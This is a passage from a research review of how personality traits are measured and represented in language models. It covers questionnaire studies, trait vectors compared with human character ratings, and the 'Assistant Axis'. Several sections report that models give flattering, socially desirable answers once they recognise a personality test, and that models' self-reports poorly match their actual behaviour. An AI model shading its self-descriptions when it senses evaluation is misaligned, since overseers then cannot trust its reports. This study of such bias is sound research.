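Other studies tested whether models can predict how traits go together in real people. *AI can outperform humans in predicting correlations between personality items* (Schoenegger, Greenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus predicted these correlations better than most laypeople and most academic experts, but the median of the experts' predictions was better than the models' on most measures. In *From Five Dimensions to Many* (2025), models received people's Big Five answers and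 predicted their answers on other psychological scales. The correlations among the predicted scores closely matched those in the human data (R² above 0.88), much more closely than predictions based on similarity of wording did. These results are good evidence that models encode how traits go together in people.

### Questionnaires for 244 models

Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues (2026), in *Personality Without Persons?*, asked whether the Big Five also describe differences between the models themselves. They first assessed whether the items in five questionnaires were suitable for a language model. The original items, which psychologists wrote for people, were not suitable, but some versions adapted for language models were. The researchers then gave the best questionnaire to 244 models from 49 families, and each model rated itself.

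Differences between models accounted for only 3% of the variance in scores. Four of the five dimensions had correlations of at least 0.92 with each other, so a model that scored high on one almost always scored high on the other three. Comparisons of base and instruction-tuned versions suggested that tuning shifted scores towards socially desirable traits.

A related failure appears when one model plays many characters. Sühr, Samadi and colleagues (2023), in *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models*, had GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 each complete a 60-item Big Five questionnaire as 100 different personas. In human data, the items for each trait load mainly on a component of their own. None of the three models' answers showed this pattern. The personas came from short descriptions with lines such as "I love to hike". Unlike the GPT-4 stories, these descriptions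 were not designed to cover the Big Five evenly.

| Study | In place of the rated persons | What the researchers factored | Structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cutler and Condon | 1,024 vector coordinates | Vectors for 435 adjectives | Three clear components |
| Suh and colleagues | 208 fictional authors | Probabilities of 100 adjectives | Five mixed components |
| Sühr and colleagues | 100 personas per model | Answers to 60 items | No clean five-factor structure |
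| Zierahn and colleagues | 244 models | Big Five questionnaire answers | Four of the five dimensions merged |

### Desirable answers and collapsed factors

A tendency to give desirable answers could merge the dimensions in the following way. Suppose that every trait is scored towards its desirable end, and that model i's score on trait t is

s_it = μ_t + g_i + e_it

Here μ_t is the average for the trait, g_i is the model's general tendency to give desirable answers, and e_it is whatever is specific to that model and trait. If g and e are independent and the variance of e is the same for every trait, any two traits correlate at

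r = Var(g) / (Var(g) + Var(e))

The correlation reaches 0.92 when the variance of g is 11.5 times that of e. It depends only on this ratio, so both variances can be tiny. Models' scores can therefore be nearly identical, as the 3% figure implies, even when the traits are very highly correlated.

In *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses*, Salecha, Ireland and colleagues (2024) gave models a 100-item Big Five questionnaire and varied the number of items in each prompt. When GPT-4 got 20 items at once instead of one, its neuroticism score fell from 2.87 to 2.02 on a five-point scale and its other four scores rose. The average shift was 1.2 human standard deviations. GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3 needed only five items to identify a personality test more than 90% of the time. Telling GPT-4 that it was taking a personality test had a similar effect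 on its scores to showing it five items.

Models have many opportunities to learn which questionnaire answers score well. *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs* (2025) tested models for knowledge of standard questionnaires and their scoring rules, and found contamination in most of them. *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* (2025) found that models can often tell which trait a standard item measures. Such a model could answer all the items for a trait consistently without having a stable disposition.

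The profiles of recent models fit this explanation fairly well. In *Effects of personality steering on cooperative behavior in large language model agents*, GPT-5 averaged 4.69 for conscientiousness (compared with 3.55 for people), 4.27 for agreeableness (3.66) and 2.11 for neuroticism (3.04). Not every trait is closer to the desirable end than in people, since GPT-5 averaged 3.10 for extraversion, close to the human 3.18.

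### A rival explanation

Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, attribute most differences between models to a simpler habit, which is favouring one end of the answer scale whatever the question. They gave 56 instruction-tuned models a 300-item questionnaire in which about half of the items for each trait are reversed, such as "I keep my cool" for neuroticism. Their equation for respondent i's answer to item j is

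x_ij = m + k_j(θ_i − m) + b_i + ε_ij

where m is the midpoint of the scale, θ_i the trait, b_i the response bias and ε_ij noise. The key k_j is +1 for a normal item and −1 for a reversed one. On average, normal items give θ_i + b_i and reversed items give 2m − θ_i + b_i. If the trait and the bias are independent, the covariance of these two averages across respondents is Var(b) − Var(θ). It is negative when respondents differ mainly in the trait and positive when they differ mainly in the bias.

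For neuroticism, the correlation between the two averages was −0.82 among 20,993 people and +0.68 among the models. The share of the variation due to bias is (1 + ρ)/2, where ρ is this correlation, so it was 9% for the people and 84% for the models. Across all five traits, this share ranged from 9% to 16% for people and from 81% to 90% for models. The most capable models had less bias than the other models, but still more than people.

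Meyer and colleagues argue that this bias is neither a tendency to agree nor a preference for desirable answers. A tendency to agree would push all the models in the same direction, but some favoured high numbers and others low ones. A preference for desirable answers would raise agreement with "I keep my cool" and lower agreement with "I worry about things", so their equation would count it as part of the trait rather than as this bias.

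A bias towards high numbers or a tendency to give desirable answers could merge the questionnaire's dimensions, but the two affect neuroticism scores differently. If most items are worded in the same direction, a model that favours high numbers will score high on both neuroticism and agreeableness. A model that gives desirable answers will score low on neuroticism and high on agreeableness. A bias towards high numbers also does not readily explain why instruction tuning would shift scores towards desirable traits, because the desirable end is high for some traits and low for others.

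Both habits probably contribute. If instruction tuning pushes all models towards the same desirable profile, it changes their average scores but adds little to the differences between them, so response bias can account for most of those differences. The number of items per prompt may matter too. Meyer and colleagues presented each item in a separate conversation for this test and found models close to the midpoint on every trait. GPT-4 was also fairly close to the midpoint when Salecha and colleagues asked one question at a time. There is therefore good evidence that desirable responding shifts the scores, and it could plausibly cause the factors to merge too, though this is unproven.

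Some studies report more distinctive profiles. *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling* (2026) found that profiles are repeatable and that the identity of the model explains substantial variation. *Is your LLM an Agressive Narcissist with Depression?* (2026) also describes profiles as coherent and relatively stable. But repeatability alone does not establish a trait, because a model's response biases are also stable.

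Even when questions are written specially for language models, the answers predict the models' behaviour poorly. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, wrote 300 items about behaviour such as refusing requests and adding disclaimers, and gave each item to 25 models 30 times. The answers yielded five reliable factors unlike the Big Five, but the models' scores had an average correlation of only 0.09 with human ratings of their actual replies. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, scored as far less guarded than the average model on the questionnaire, while the raters judged it slightly more guarded than average.

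### Knowing about traits and answering about oneself

The findings of the adjective studies and the questionnaire studies are compatible. If 244 applicants for the same job took a personality test and all answered as the ideal employee would, their scores would hardly differ, and the small differences would mostly reflect how far each applicant had adjusted their answers towards that ideal. A factor analysis of those scores would yield one dimension, even if every applicant had a detailed implicit personality theory and knew, for example, that careless people are often disorganised and that anxious people are not always unkind.

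In *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs*, Okada, Furukawa and Bunji (2026) had nine models answer questionnaires as 50 personas with known Big Five profiles, once with instructions to be honest and once with instructions to make the best possible impression. On ordinary rating scales, the instruction to impress shifted the scores strongly towards the desirable ends. The shift was much smaller when the models compared pairs of statements about different traits that were almost equally desirable, and the scores still largely reflected the personas' profiles. The models could therefore express distinct traits when neither statement was much more flattering than the other. Because the models were told to fake their answers, the experiment does not measure how much they distort them spontaneously.

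Neither kind of output can reveal how a model represents traits internally, because different internal arrangements can produce the same words. In a simplified model, the last step gives each possible token a score u·h, where h is the final activation and u is a vector for that token. Take any invertible matrix A, and replace every h with Ah and every u with (Aᵀ)⁻¹u. Each score stays the same:

((Aᵀ)⁻¹u)·(Ah) = uᵀA⁻¹Ah = u·h

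The model would therefore give the same probability to every adjective and the same answer to every questionnaire, but the angles between its trait directions could change. Suppose the directions for kindness and generosity are (1, 0) and (0, 1), with a cosine of 0, and A has rows (1, 0.5) and (0.5, 1). The directions become (1, 0.5) and (0.5, 1), and their cosine rises to 0.8. Two models with identical answers can therefore have very different trait-relation matrices. A high cosine also does not guarantee that steering towards kindness will raise generosity, because adding (1, 0.5) to Ah changes every score exactly as much as adding (1, 0) to h did.

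## Comparing a model's trait map with human ratings

Geng and colleagues measured activations in Qwen 2.5-7B-Instruct to map how the model arranges 385 traits internally. They compared this map with one they built from 77.4 million human ratings of fictional characters. The two maps match closely, although part of the match may come from the way the researchers prompted the model.

### The human ratings

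The ratings come from an online quiz by the Open Source Psychometrics Project, which releases its data publicly. Volunteers choose the fictional worlds they know, such as *Harry Potter*. The site then shows them a character and a scale, such as Hermione Granger and cowardly–brave, and they pick a point between 1 and 100. A session covers only about 20 random combinations of character and scale, so each character's average combines the opinions of many people. The November 2023 release contains 3.4 million sessions, 2,125 characters and 499 scales.

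Geng and colleagues removed careless and implausibly fast raters, who made up less than 1% of the total. They kept a scale only if at least ten characters averaged 30 or below and at least ten averaged 70 or above, because a scale on which nearly every character scores near the middle can't distinguish between them. They also dropped scales about age, gender, looks, occupation and similar attributes. This left 414 scales and 2,000 characters, with a median of 26 ratings per character on each scale.

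Each scale now has a list of 2,000 averages, and the correlation between two lists is one entry in the human trait-relation matrix. For instance, joyful–miserable and sunny–gloomy will correlate strongly if people rate mostly the same characters as miserable and gloomy.

The human matrix is extremely reliable. The researchers split the sessions into two random halves 100 times and built a matrix from each half, and the two matrices correlated at 0.998 on average. Any sizeable disagreement between the human map and the model's must therefore have a cause other than noise in the ratings.

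Reliable ratings can still be unrepresentative. The raters were self-selected volunteers, as *The queer Hero versus the Fool bias of the queer trait* (2026) notes of an earlier version of the data. *Archetypes and gender in fiction* (2026) counts 1,217 male and 782 female characters. It also reports that masculine–feminine ranked seventh among more than 400 scales in describing how the characters vary, so Geng and colleagues left out a distinction that mattered a good deal to the raters when they excluded gender. The characters are also fictional, and writers often give a villain several vices at once, which may make traits correlate more strongly in fiction than in real people.

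### From joyful and miserable to a direction

On the model side, the researchers followed the same procedure for every scale. For joyful–miserable, they took the five characters with the highest human ratings for joy and the five with the highest for misery. Gemini 2.5 Flash then wrote ten short situations in which a joyful person and a miserable person would behave differently. The instructions ruled out situations that were obviously about joy or misery, and those in which one reaction was more ethical or competent than the other. GPT-4.1-mini checked the situations, and Gemini rewrote those that failed.

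Qwen answered each situation in character, following a system prompt that named both a character and a trait, such as "You are Petyr Baelish from Game of Thrones, known for being cunning". Ten situations, five characters and three attempts at each gave 150 answers for the joyful end and 150 for the miserable end. GPT-4.1-mini then rated every answer from 0 (joyful) to 100 (miserable). The researchers kept joyful answers that scored at most 30 and miserable ones that scored at least 70, and they dropped any scale with fewer than ten usable answers at either end. This left 385 of the 414 scales.

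The last steps follow the contrastive method, using activations from layer 20, and produce a vector that points from joy towards misery. Its correlation with the sunny–gloomy vector, computed without asking Qwen how the two scales are related, is one entry in the model's matrix. The human matrix has an entry for the same pair of scales.

### How closely the maps agree

The 385 scales form 73,920 pairs. Across these pairs, the human and model entries have a Mantel correlation of 0.765, so a straight-line prediction from the human matrix accounts for about 59% of the variance in the model's. When the researchers shuffled the trait labels 10,000 times, the correlations centred on zero with a standard deviation of 0.0037, and none came close to 0.765.

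An overall figure can hide traits that the model places badly. Geng and colleagues therefore compared the human and model matrices one row at a time. Each row lists one scale's correlations with all the other scales, and they correlated each human row with the model's row for the same scale. The median of these correlations was 0.80 and the mean was 0.74.

| Best match | r | Worst match | r |
|---|---|---|---|
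| empath–psychopath | 0.92 | activist–nonpartisan | −0.14 |
| mad–glad | 0.92 | androgynous–gendered | −0.04 |
| bitter–sweet | 0.92 | aloof–obsessed | −0.02 |
| open–guarded | 0.92 | insider–outsider | 0.01 |
| positive–negative | 0.92 | chronically single–serial dater | 0.03 |

Geng and colleagues explain that the traits with the highest correlations show clearly in behaviour, while those with the lowest are vague stereotypes or apply to few characters. This is convincing for a scale like Coke–Pepsi (0.10), but less so for leisurely–hurried (0.15) and resigned–resistant (0.20), which describe ordinary behaviour. A model can act out "hurried" in a single scene, whereas people rate a character as hurried based on a whole story, and the two may imply different things about the character's other traits.

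Some of the disagreement probably comes from the model's vectors. The researchers computed several directions for each trait, each from one pair of characters at opposite ends of the trait. Two directions for the same trait had a median correlation of 0.595, compared with 0.003 for directions from different traits. The vectors therefore capture the trait, but they also depend on which characters the model was playing. Traits with a wider gap between the judge's scores for the two ends tended to match the human ratings better (r = 0.31).

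The threshold for keeping an answer mattered less. On the 112 scales with enough answers under every filter the researchers tried, the Mantel correlation was 0.864 with the original thresholds and between 0.832 and 0.865 with stricter ones. The correlation was higher on these scales than on the full set, perhaps because the traits a model can express strongly are also the ones people judge most consistently.

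### Two broad axes

A principal component analysis of the 385 vectors gave two large components, PC1 with 37% of the variance and PC2 with 22%. The third accounts for less than 10%. The scales with high loadings on PC1 include knowledgeable–ignorant, diligent–lazy, vague–precise and deep–shallow. Those with high loadings on PC2 include warm–cold, friendly–unfriendly, forgiving–vengeful and joyful–miserable. Geng and colleagues interpret the two components as intellectual competence and social warmth, and note that they closely resemble the axes that Rosenberg's team found in 1968.

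The model's trait space has more than two dimensions. It takes 21 components to reach 90% of the variance, and the participation ratio is 5.16. The reciprocal of this ratio, 1/5.16 = 0.194, is the sum of the components' squared shares of the variance. The first two components contribute 0.37² + 0.22² = 0.185 of that sum, so the remaining components barely affect the ratio even though they hold 41% of the variance. The ratio is close to five by coincidence and has nothing to do with the Big Five.

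The order of the two ends of each scale is arbitrary, and it can distort an analysis that subtracts the average vector. The distortion is small here because the average of the 385 vectors is only 6.8% as long as a typical vector.

The average could be small even if there were a general good–bad dimension. Suppose g is a large vector pointing from bad to good, and every scale's vector contains either +g or −g, depending on which trait is named first. A scale like ignorant–knowledgeable would contain +g, and one like warm–cold would contain −g. With about as many scales in each order, the g components would cancel in the average but still dominate PC1. Both of the model's main axes have a desirable and an undesirable end, as the 1968 axes did, so approval could account for part of each. However, a single good–bad dimension could not produce two separate axes.

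The match with the 1968 axes is based on their labels, since Geng and colleagues did not rotate one set of axes onto the other and measure the fit. The character ratings offer a closer comparison. *Archetypometrics of 'Friends'* (Zhang, Prama and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier analysis that decomposed ratings of the 2,000 characters on 464 scales and found that six dimensions accounted for 74.6% of the variance. The first three run from fool to hero, from angel to demon and from traditionalist to adventurer, and *Ousiometrics* (2021) aligns them with power, danger and structure. Power is fairly close to competence, and danger to a lack of warmth, so the model's two main axes have plausible counterparts in the human data. Structure has no obvious match with either axis. It may correspond to one of the model's smaller components, but nobody has reported a component-by-component comparison.

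PC1 could also partly reflect writing style. The vectors average over every token in an answer, and a knowledgeable, precise character will use longer words and more careful sentences than an ignorant, vague one. The small vocabulary–big vocabulary scale is among those with a high loading. Factual, diligent and precise also describe a typical chatbot's answers well, so PC1 may have something in common with the assistant-like main axis that Lu and colleagues found among roles.

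### Synonyms, PC1 and named characters

Geng and colleagues repeated the comparison under several conditions to see what the match depends on.

| Comparison | Scales | Mantel r |
|---|---|---|
| Main result | 385 | 0.765 |
| Average vector subtracted | 385 | 0.764 |
| Pairs within synonym clusters removed | 385 | 0.708 |
| PC1 removed from the model's vectors | 385 | 0.614 |
| Prompts with character and trait | 220 | 0.775 |
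| Prompts with character only | 220 | 0.707 |
| Prompts with trait only | 220 | 0.635 |

To remove synonyms, the researchers linked any two scales whose human ratings had a correlation of at least 0.8, positive or negative. Scales connected by a chain of links formed a cluster, and the researchers left out every pair within a cluster. This rule removed far more than synonyms. It excluded 15,297 pairs, which is possible with 385 scales only if at least one cluster contained 81 or more. A cluster that large must include many pairs that nobody would call synonyms, connected only through intermediate traits. The correlation across the remaining pairs was still 0.708, so near-synonyms do not explain the match.

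Removing PC1 had a larger effect. When the researchers subtracted each vector's component along PC1 and rebuilt the model's matrix, the correlation fell to 0.614. Much of the agreement therefore lies outside the model's largest axis. The human matrix still contained whatever corresponds to PC1, so 0.614 may understate how well the remaining structure matches. Warmth, however, remained in both matrices. Removing both competence and warmth from both matrices would show whether the maps agree on anything finer.

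The choice of characters raises a risk of circularity, because Geng and colleagues used the human ratings to decide which characters Qwen should play and then compared Qwen's activations with the same ratings. Each of the 385 scales needed ten characters, and the study used 877 characters in total, so the average character served more than four scales. Scales that people rate similarly will tend to share characters.

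Shared characters could produce a match even if the model knew nothing about traits. Suppose that playing a character only adds a unit vector for that character's voice, and that all these voices are at right angles. The vector for a scale is then

h = (a₁ + … + a₅)/5 − (b₁ + … + b₅)/5

where the a are the voices of the characters at one end and the b those at the other. Its squared length is 10/25. If two scales share k of their five characters at each end, the dot product of their vectors is 2k/25, so their cosine is

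(2k/25) / (10/25) = k/5

Two scales that share four characters at each end would have a cosine of 0.8. Because the human ratings determine which characters the scales share, the model's matrix would resemble the human one even if the model encoded nothing about how traits are related.

The trait-only prompts avoid this problem because they name no characters. To compare the prompts fairly, the researchers used only the 220 scales that had enough answers for all three kinds of prompt. The correlation was 0.635 with trait-only prompts and 0.775 with prompts that named both a character and a trait. Most of the match therefore does not come from the choice of characters.

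The difference of 0.14 is harder to interpret because naming characters may let the human ratings leak into the vectors, but it may also give the model a better idea of how to behave. Trait-only prompts produced enough answers for 63% of scales, compared with 96% when the prompt also named a character, so the model expressed traits better with a character to imitate. Leaving out every pair of scales that share a character would help to separate the two explanations. Until someone does this, 0.635 is the safer estimate of the match, though it covers only 220 scales and omits at least 18 of the 54 that have a harmful end.

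### Recognising characters by what they say

If the 385 directions represent traits, they should also work on text that the researchers did not use to build them. Geng and colleagues collected quotations from Wikiquote for 256 characters that Qwen had not played, with at least 300 words for each. They ran each character's lines through Qwen, averaged the layer-20 activations over all the tokens, and correlated the result with each trait vector:

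π_T(P) = Pearson(a(P), h_T)

Here a(P) is the average activation for passage P and h_T is the vector for trait T. The researchers compared each character's personality profile, made up of the 385 values of π_T, with the character's human ratings. The median correlation was 0.33 over all 385 scales and 0.40 over the 195 scales whose row correlation with the human matrix was above 0.8. The 0.33 is the fairer figure, because the researchers chose the 195 scales for their agreement with the human ratings. The correlation was positive for about 95% of the characters on all the scales and 93% on the selected ones.

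The highest reported agreement was 0.77, for Michael Corleone from *The Godfather*. The method failed on some other characters. Little John, the loyal companion in *Robin Hood*, speaks bluntly, and his profile came out as cold and self-interested (r = −0.51). Aladdin talks cleverly and came out as studious, although people see him as a goof-off. Denny Crane, an ageing lawyer in *Boston Legal*, sounds confident and came out as focused, while people rate him as absent-minded. Geng and colleagues conclude that the method detects the persona in a character's speech, which in fiction often differs from the character's underlying personality.

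These errors also suggest that the profiles depend more on how a character talks than on what Qwen has learned about the character, which fits the idea that PC1 partly reflects style. Qwen may have seen many famous lines in training, so it could recognise the speaker and draw on what people have written about them. But a model that relied on such knowledge should not have mistaken Aladdin for a scholar.

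The agreement may include a component that has nothing to do with the individual character. Activations tend to share a constant offset m, so one can write a(P) = m + d(P), where d(P) is specific to the passage. The product with a trait vector is then

a(P)·h_T = m·h_T + d(P)·h_T

The first term is the same for every passage, so all 256 profiles share a common part. If that part resembles the average human rating of a fictional character, most characters will show some agreement even when their lines contribute nothing. The permutation test does not rule this out, because shuffling the trait labels destroys the common part as well. Comparing each profile with the ratings of other characters would be a better control. Still, the researchers' examples include both heroes and villains with correlations between 0.50 and 0.73, and one shared profile could hardly fit both.

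A model can hold a detailed map of traits without applying it to itself. In *Self-reported archetypes and behavioral failures in Large Language Models*, Prama, Beauregard and colleagues (2026) asked 22 models to rate themselves on 464 of the quiz's scales, one scale per prompt. To test whether the self-ratings were related to each other in the same way as human ratings of characters, they used the correlations in the human data to predict each self-rating from the model's other 463. They then correlated the predictions with the actual self-ratings. For Qwen2.5-7B, this correlation was only 0.30, which suggests that the model describes itself far less coherently than it represents people, although the figure isn't directly comparable with the Mantel correlation of 0.765.

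The closed models in the same study, including GPT, Claude and Gemini versions, scored between 0.76 and 0.87. These scores do not necessarily reflect better self-knowledge. People tend to rate characters with one good quality as having others too, so a model that always chose the flattering end would also score highly. Prama and colleagues found that these models mostly rated themselves towards "hero" and "angel".

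No one has tested whether Qwen uses its trait map when it generates text. Testing this requires an intervention, such as adding the vector for one trait and measuring changes in the others.

### Word meaning or knowledge of people

Geng and colleagues take the match as evidence that the structure of personality impressions is latent in language, because Qwen has learned about people only from text and organises traits much as human raters do. They therefore expect other capable systems trained on human language to arrive at the same broad axes. So far the evidence comes from only one model, which had already been post-trained, so it does not show how much of the map would exist in a base model.

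A model could pick up a trait structure from text in two ways. It could learn that kind people are often generous from descriptions of how real and fictional people behave. Or it could place "kind" and "generous" close together only because the words overlap in meaning, as it might with "large" and "huge", without learning which qualities people combine.

Psychologists had the same argument about human raters. In the 1970s the anthropologists Richard Shweder and Roy D'Andrade proposed the systematic distortion hypothesis: when people rate others from memory, they fill in what they have forgotten with traits similar in meaning to those they remember. The correlations in their ratings would then reflect the meanings of the trait words more than the behaviour of the people rated.

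*Personality Traits* (Romer and Revelle, 1984) summarises the evidence from seven studies. Each allowed a comparison of three matrices: correlations among behaviours that observers counted as they happened, correlations among later ratings from memory, and similarities in meaning among the behaviour categories. The memory matrix correlated at 0.75 with the meaning matrix, but only at about 0.25 with the matrix of observed behaviour. In data from a 1931 study of 30 boys at a summer camp, for example, loud expressions of delight or disapproval correlated at only 0.08 with talking a lot at the table when observers counted both, but at 0.92 in the later ratings.

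Romer and Revelle blame the method of counting. Observers in such studies usually recorded each action under the one category that fitted best, so an action recorded as "dominant" did not count as "extraverted", even if it was both. If eight categories each occur equally often and only one can be recorded per action, any two of them correlate at −1/7, however similar they are in meaning. The counts would therefore underestimate how strongly related behaviours correlate.

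They tested this explanation with eight psychology students, who read 32 descriptions of invented people, such as "Rick was self-confident at the meeting". Four students chose the best of eight traits for each description. The other four rated every description on all eight traits. Afterwards, both groups rated the people from memory.

| Matrices compared | One best trait | Ratings on all traits |
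|---|---|---|
| Immediate judgements and meaning | 0.40 | 0.71 |
| Memory and meaning | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| Immediate judgements and memory | 0.45 | 0.91 |

In the first group, memories were closer to word meaning than immediate judgements were, as Shweder and D'Andrade had reported. In the second group, word meaning shaped immediate judgements as much as it shaped memories, so its influence had not come from forgetting.

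The experiment is a strong objection to the claim about memory, but it does not establish that behaviours go together in real life. It had only four students in each group, and the descriptions already contained trait adjectives, so meaning was bound to influence the judgements. *Fact and fiction in implicit personality theory* (Borkenau and Ostendorf, 1987) comes closer because it studied real behaviour, using videotapes of eight discussion groups of six people each. Raters counted 16 types of behaviour as they occurred, using two coding schemes. People's beliefs about which behaviours go together accurately reflected the correlations among these counts. Stolier, Hehman and Freeman (2020) also point out that decades of personality research have found correlations among people's actual traits.

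Explanations based on word meaning and on behaviour can therefore both be partly right. Languages may have groups of similar trait words partly because certain behaviours often occur together. If so, a model that learned only the vocabulary would also have learned something about people. The systematic distortion hypothesis is too strong if it denies this link, but it is still a good reason not to treat correlations among ratings as direct measurements of behaviour.

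The comparison with Qwen cannot show how much each source contributes. The human matrix is based on ratings people made from memory, so it already includes any influence of word meaning. The rated characters are fictional, so the stories are the only record of their behaviour. The prompts do not separate the sources either. Trait-only prompts name no characters but still contain the trait word. Character-only prompts leave out the trait word, but the researchers chose the characters using human ratings on that trait.

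The synonym control helps somewhat because it removes traits that people treat as interchangeable, but it leaves weaker similarities of meaning, such as the positive tone shared by "friendly" and "cheerful". A more informative baseline would be a third matrix built only from the meanings of the words at the two ends of each scale, with no characters, situations or answers. If that matrix matched the human ratings about as well as Qwen's activations do, word meanings would be enough to explain the result. If Qwen's matrix matched clearly better, the model must have learned something about how people describe one another that the trait words alone do not contain.

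## Roles, traits and the default assistant

The comparison with human ratings covered only one model and left out the default assistant, the polite character that answers when the user hasn't asked for a different one. Lu and colleagues mapped roles and traits in three larger models, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, and measured where the default assistant lies among the roles. In each model, the main axis runs from roles that resemble the assistant to roles that do not.

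### A map of 275 roles

The researchers worked with Claude Sonnet 4 to list 275 human and non-human roles, such as "gamer", "editor", "oracle" and "hive". Each role had five system prompts, and the model answered the same 240 questions under each, giving 1,200 answers per role. One question was how the model views people who take credit for others' work, because an acerbic character and a diplomatic one should answer it differently.

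A judge model sorted the answers into three groups: those that fully played the role, those that showed some of its attributes but still identified the speaker as an AI, and those that did not play it at all. The researchers discarded the last group and averaged the activations for the other two separately, so a role such as "robot" could have one vector for full role-play and one for partial. This gave 448 vectors in Gemma, 463 in Qwen and 377 in Llama. Unlike a trait vector, each role vector is a plain average with no opposite subtracted from it.

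The researchers ran PCA on the role vectors and later did the same analysis for 240 traits.

| Model | Components for 70% of role variance | Components for 70% of trait variance |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 27B | 4 | 4 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 8 | 4 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 19 | 7 |

Llama has the fewest role vectors but needs the most components, so the number of vectors does not explain the differences between models. On 18,777 ordinary chatbot replies, the role components accounted for only 19.4% to 33.6% of the variance in activations. Lu and colleagues think the rest probably reflects the content and syntax of the replies.

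To compare components across models, the researchers calculated how closely each role vector aligned with a component, then correlated these values between models. For PC1, the correlation was above 0.92 for every pair of models. One end of PC1 has characters such as "bard", "ghost" and "leviathan", and the other has "evaluator", "reviewer" and "consultant".

The later components are less similar across models. In Qwen and Llama, PC2 separates collective beings such as "swarm" and "hive" from individuals such as "teenager" and "amateur", and the correlation between the two models is 0.89. Gemma's PC2 instead runs from informal to systematic roles, and its correlation with the other two is less than 0.61. For PC3, the correlation between Qwen and Llama is 0.56, and Gemma's PC3 is almost unrelated to either.

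### Where the default assistant lies

Lu and colleagues located the default assistant by asking the same 240 questions with no system prompt or with a neutral one such as "Respond as yourself". They averaged the activations and projected the result onto the first ten role components. On a scale where the two most extreme roles are at 0 and 1, the assistant was only 0.03 from one end of PC1, but between 0.27 and 0.50 from the nearer end of each of the other nine components. The PCA did not include the default answers, so it did not force the assistant to one end.

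The partial role-play answers make this result harder to interpret, because in them the model still calls itself an AI. At least 102 roles in Llama, 173 in Gemma and 188 in Qwen contributed both a full and a partial vector. PC1 may therefore partly reflect whether the model dropped its AI identity, as well as the kind of character it played. Lu and colleagues observed that models typically keep that identity when they play roles near the assistant, such as "researcher" or "lawyer". A PCA of the full role-play vectors alone would show how much of PC1 depends on this.

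The researchers also defined an Assistant Axis directly:

a = (mean activation of the default answers) − (mean of the full role-play vectors)

In the middle layer of each model, the cosine between a and PC1 was above 0.71. Since 0.71² is about 0.5, at least half of the squared length of a lies along PC1. Lu and colleagues recommend using a in other models, because PC1 might not resemble the assistant in all of them. Representing even a single role may take more than one direction. In *Extracting Persona Subspaces Through Iterative Nullspace Projection for Modulation*, Malik and ElSherief (2026) repeatedly removed the direction that best identified a persona, and found that the persona could still be identified from other directions.

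Steering models along the Assistant Axis changes their behaviour. Lu and colleagues gave the models 50 roles close to the assistant and asked questions such as "Where did you come from?" When Qwen played an economist without steering, it said that Alibaba had developed it. When steered away from the assistant, it claimed to have been born in São Paulo. Stronger steering made Llama and Gemma write mystical, theatrical prose. The axis affects both the identity a model claims and its writing style, and this experiment cannot separate the two effects.

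A role that an assistant plays may also differ from a character in a story. *Many Are My Names* (Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) examined this in Gemma-3-4B with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks each activation into a few features from a large learned set. The researchers compared the default assistant, four assigned roles (a janitor, a teacher, a factory robot and a dog) and characters in stories the model wrote. In a middle layer, the assistant shared 44 of the analysed features with the assigned roles but only 7 with the stories. In the middle and later layers, features that made the text more assistant-like when amplified were missing from the stories.

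Any map built from role-play, including the one by Geng and colleagues, shows how an assistant plays characters. The same characters could be arranged differently when the model narrates a story about them.

The Assistant Axis also varies with language. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) repeated the extraction in Qwen3-32B for 30 languages other than English. The cosine with the English axis averaged 0.743 and ranged from 0.378 for Swahili to 0.911 for Spanish. Two independent runs had a cosine of 0.886 with each other in Swahili and 0.969 in English. If the noise in the runs is independent, one can estimate the cosine without noise by dividing by the square root of the product of these two figures:

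0.378 / √(0.886 × 0.969) = 0.41

Noise therefore explains little of the gap. The axes still have something in common, since "recommendations" or "policies" was the word most closely tied to the axis in 26 of the languages. The English axis matched the published one at 0.964, so Lu and colleagues' result for Qwen can be repeated with fewer roles and questions. However, it does not carry over fully to every language.

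### A map of 240 traits

Lu and colleagues used the contrastive method for the trait map. The table shows some of the traits at each end of the first three components.

| Component | Gemma 2 27B | Qwen 3 32B | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| PC1 | methodical, calm – mercurial, goofy | calm, solemn – mercurial, irreverent | diplomatic, supportive – flippant, bitter |
| PC2 | literal, concise – charismatic, curious | literal, grounded – rhetorical, artistic | reserved, detached – dramatic, poetic |
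| PC3 | empathetic, casual – arrogant, esoteric | forgiving, empathetic – callous, erudite | accessible, forgiving – technical, erudite |

Taken together, the three models' first trait components (PC1) run from conscientious, methodical and calm to flippant, mercurial and bitter. "Conscientious" is among the five strongest traits at its end of PC1 in all three models. PC1 correlates above 0.81 between every pair of models and reaches 0.93 between Gemma and Qwen. The later trait components agree across models better than the later role components do, and none of the first three trait components correlates below 0.70. Explaining 70% of the variance takes four to seven components here, which is similar to the 385-trait study, where it takes at least four because the first three explain less than 69%.

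Lu and colleagues interpret PC1 as measuring how assistant-like a trait is, because developers train assistants to be calm and conscientious and discourage them from being flippant or bitter. This interpretation would be less convincing without the role map, because no measurement of the assistant was used to compute the trait components.

PC1 could also run from good traits to bad ones. "Supportive" and "bitter" fit that reading, but "goofy" and "whimsical" are not really bad traits, and few people would call "solemn" a good one. PC1 looks more like restraint than goodness in Gemma and Qwen, but it is closer to a good–bad axis in Llama.

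The size of PC1 also depends on the list of traits, which includes near-synonyms such as "flippant" and "irreverent" and near-opposites such as "calm" and "temperamental". A list with fewer words for self-control and more for courage or honesty might have a different first component.

### Is assistant-likeness the same as competence?

Similar qualities appear on the competence axis that Geng and colleagues found. It includes "diligent", which is close to "conscientious", and "precise", which is close to "methodical". The roles at the assistant end of Lu and colleagues' role map include "analyst", "examiner" and "evaluator". The word lists overlap enough that competence and assistant-likeness may be partly the same direction. This is an inference from the words, because the two teams studied different models and nobody has compared the directions.

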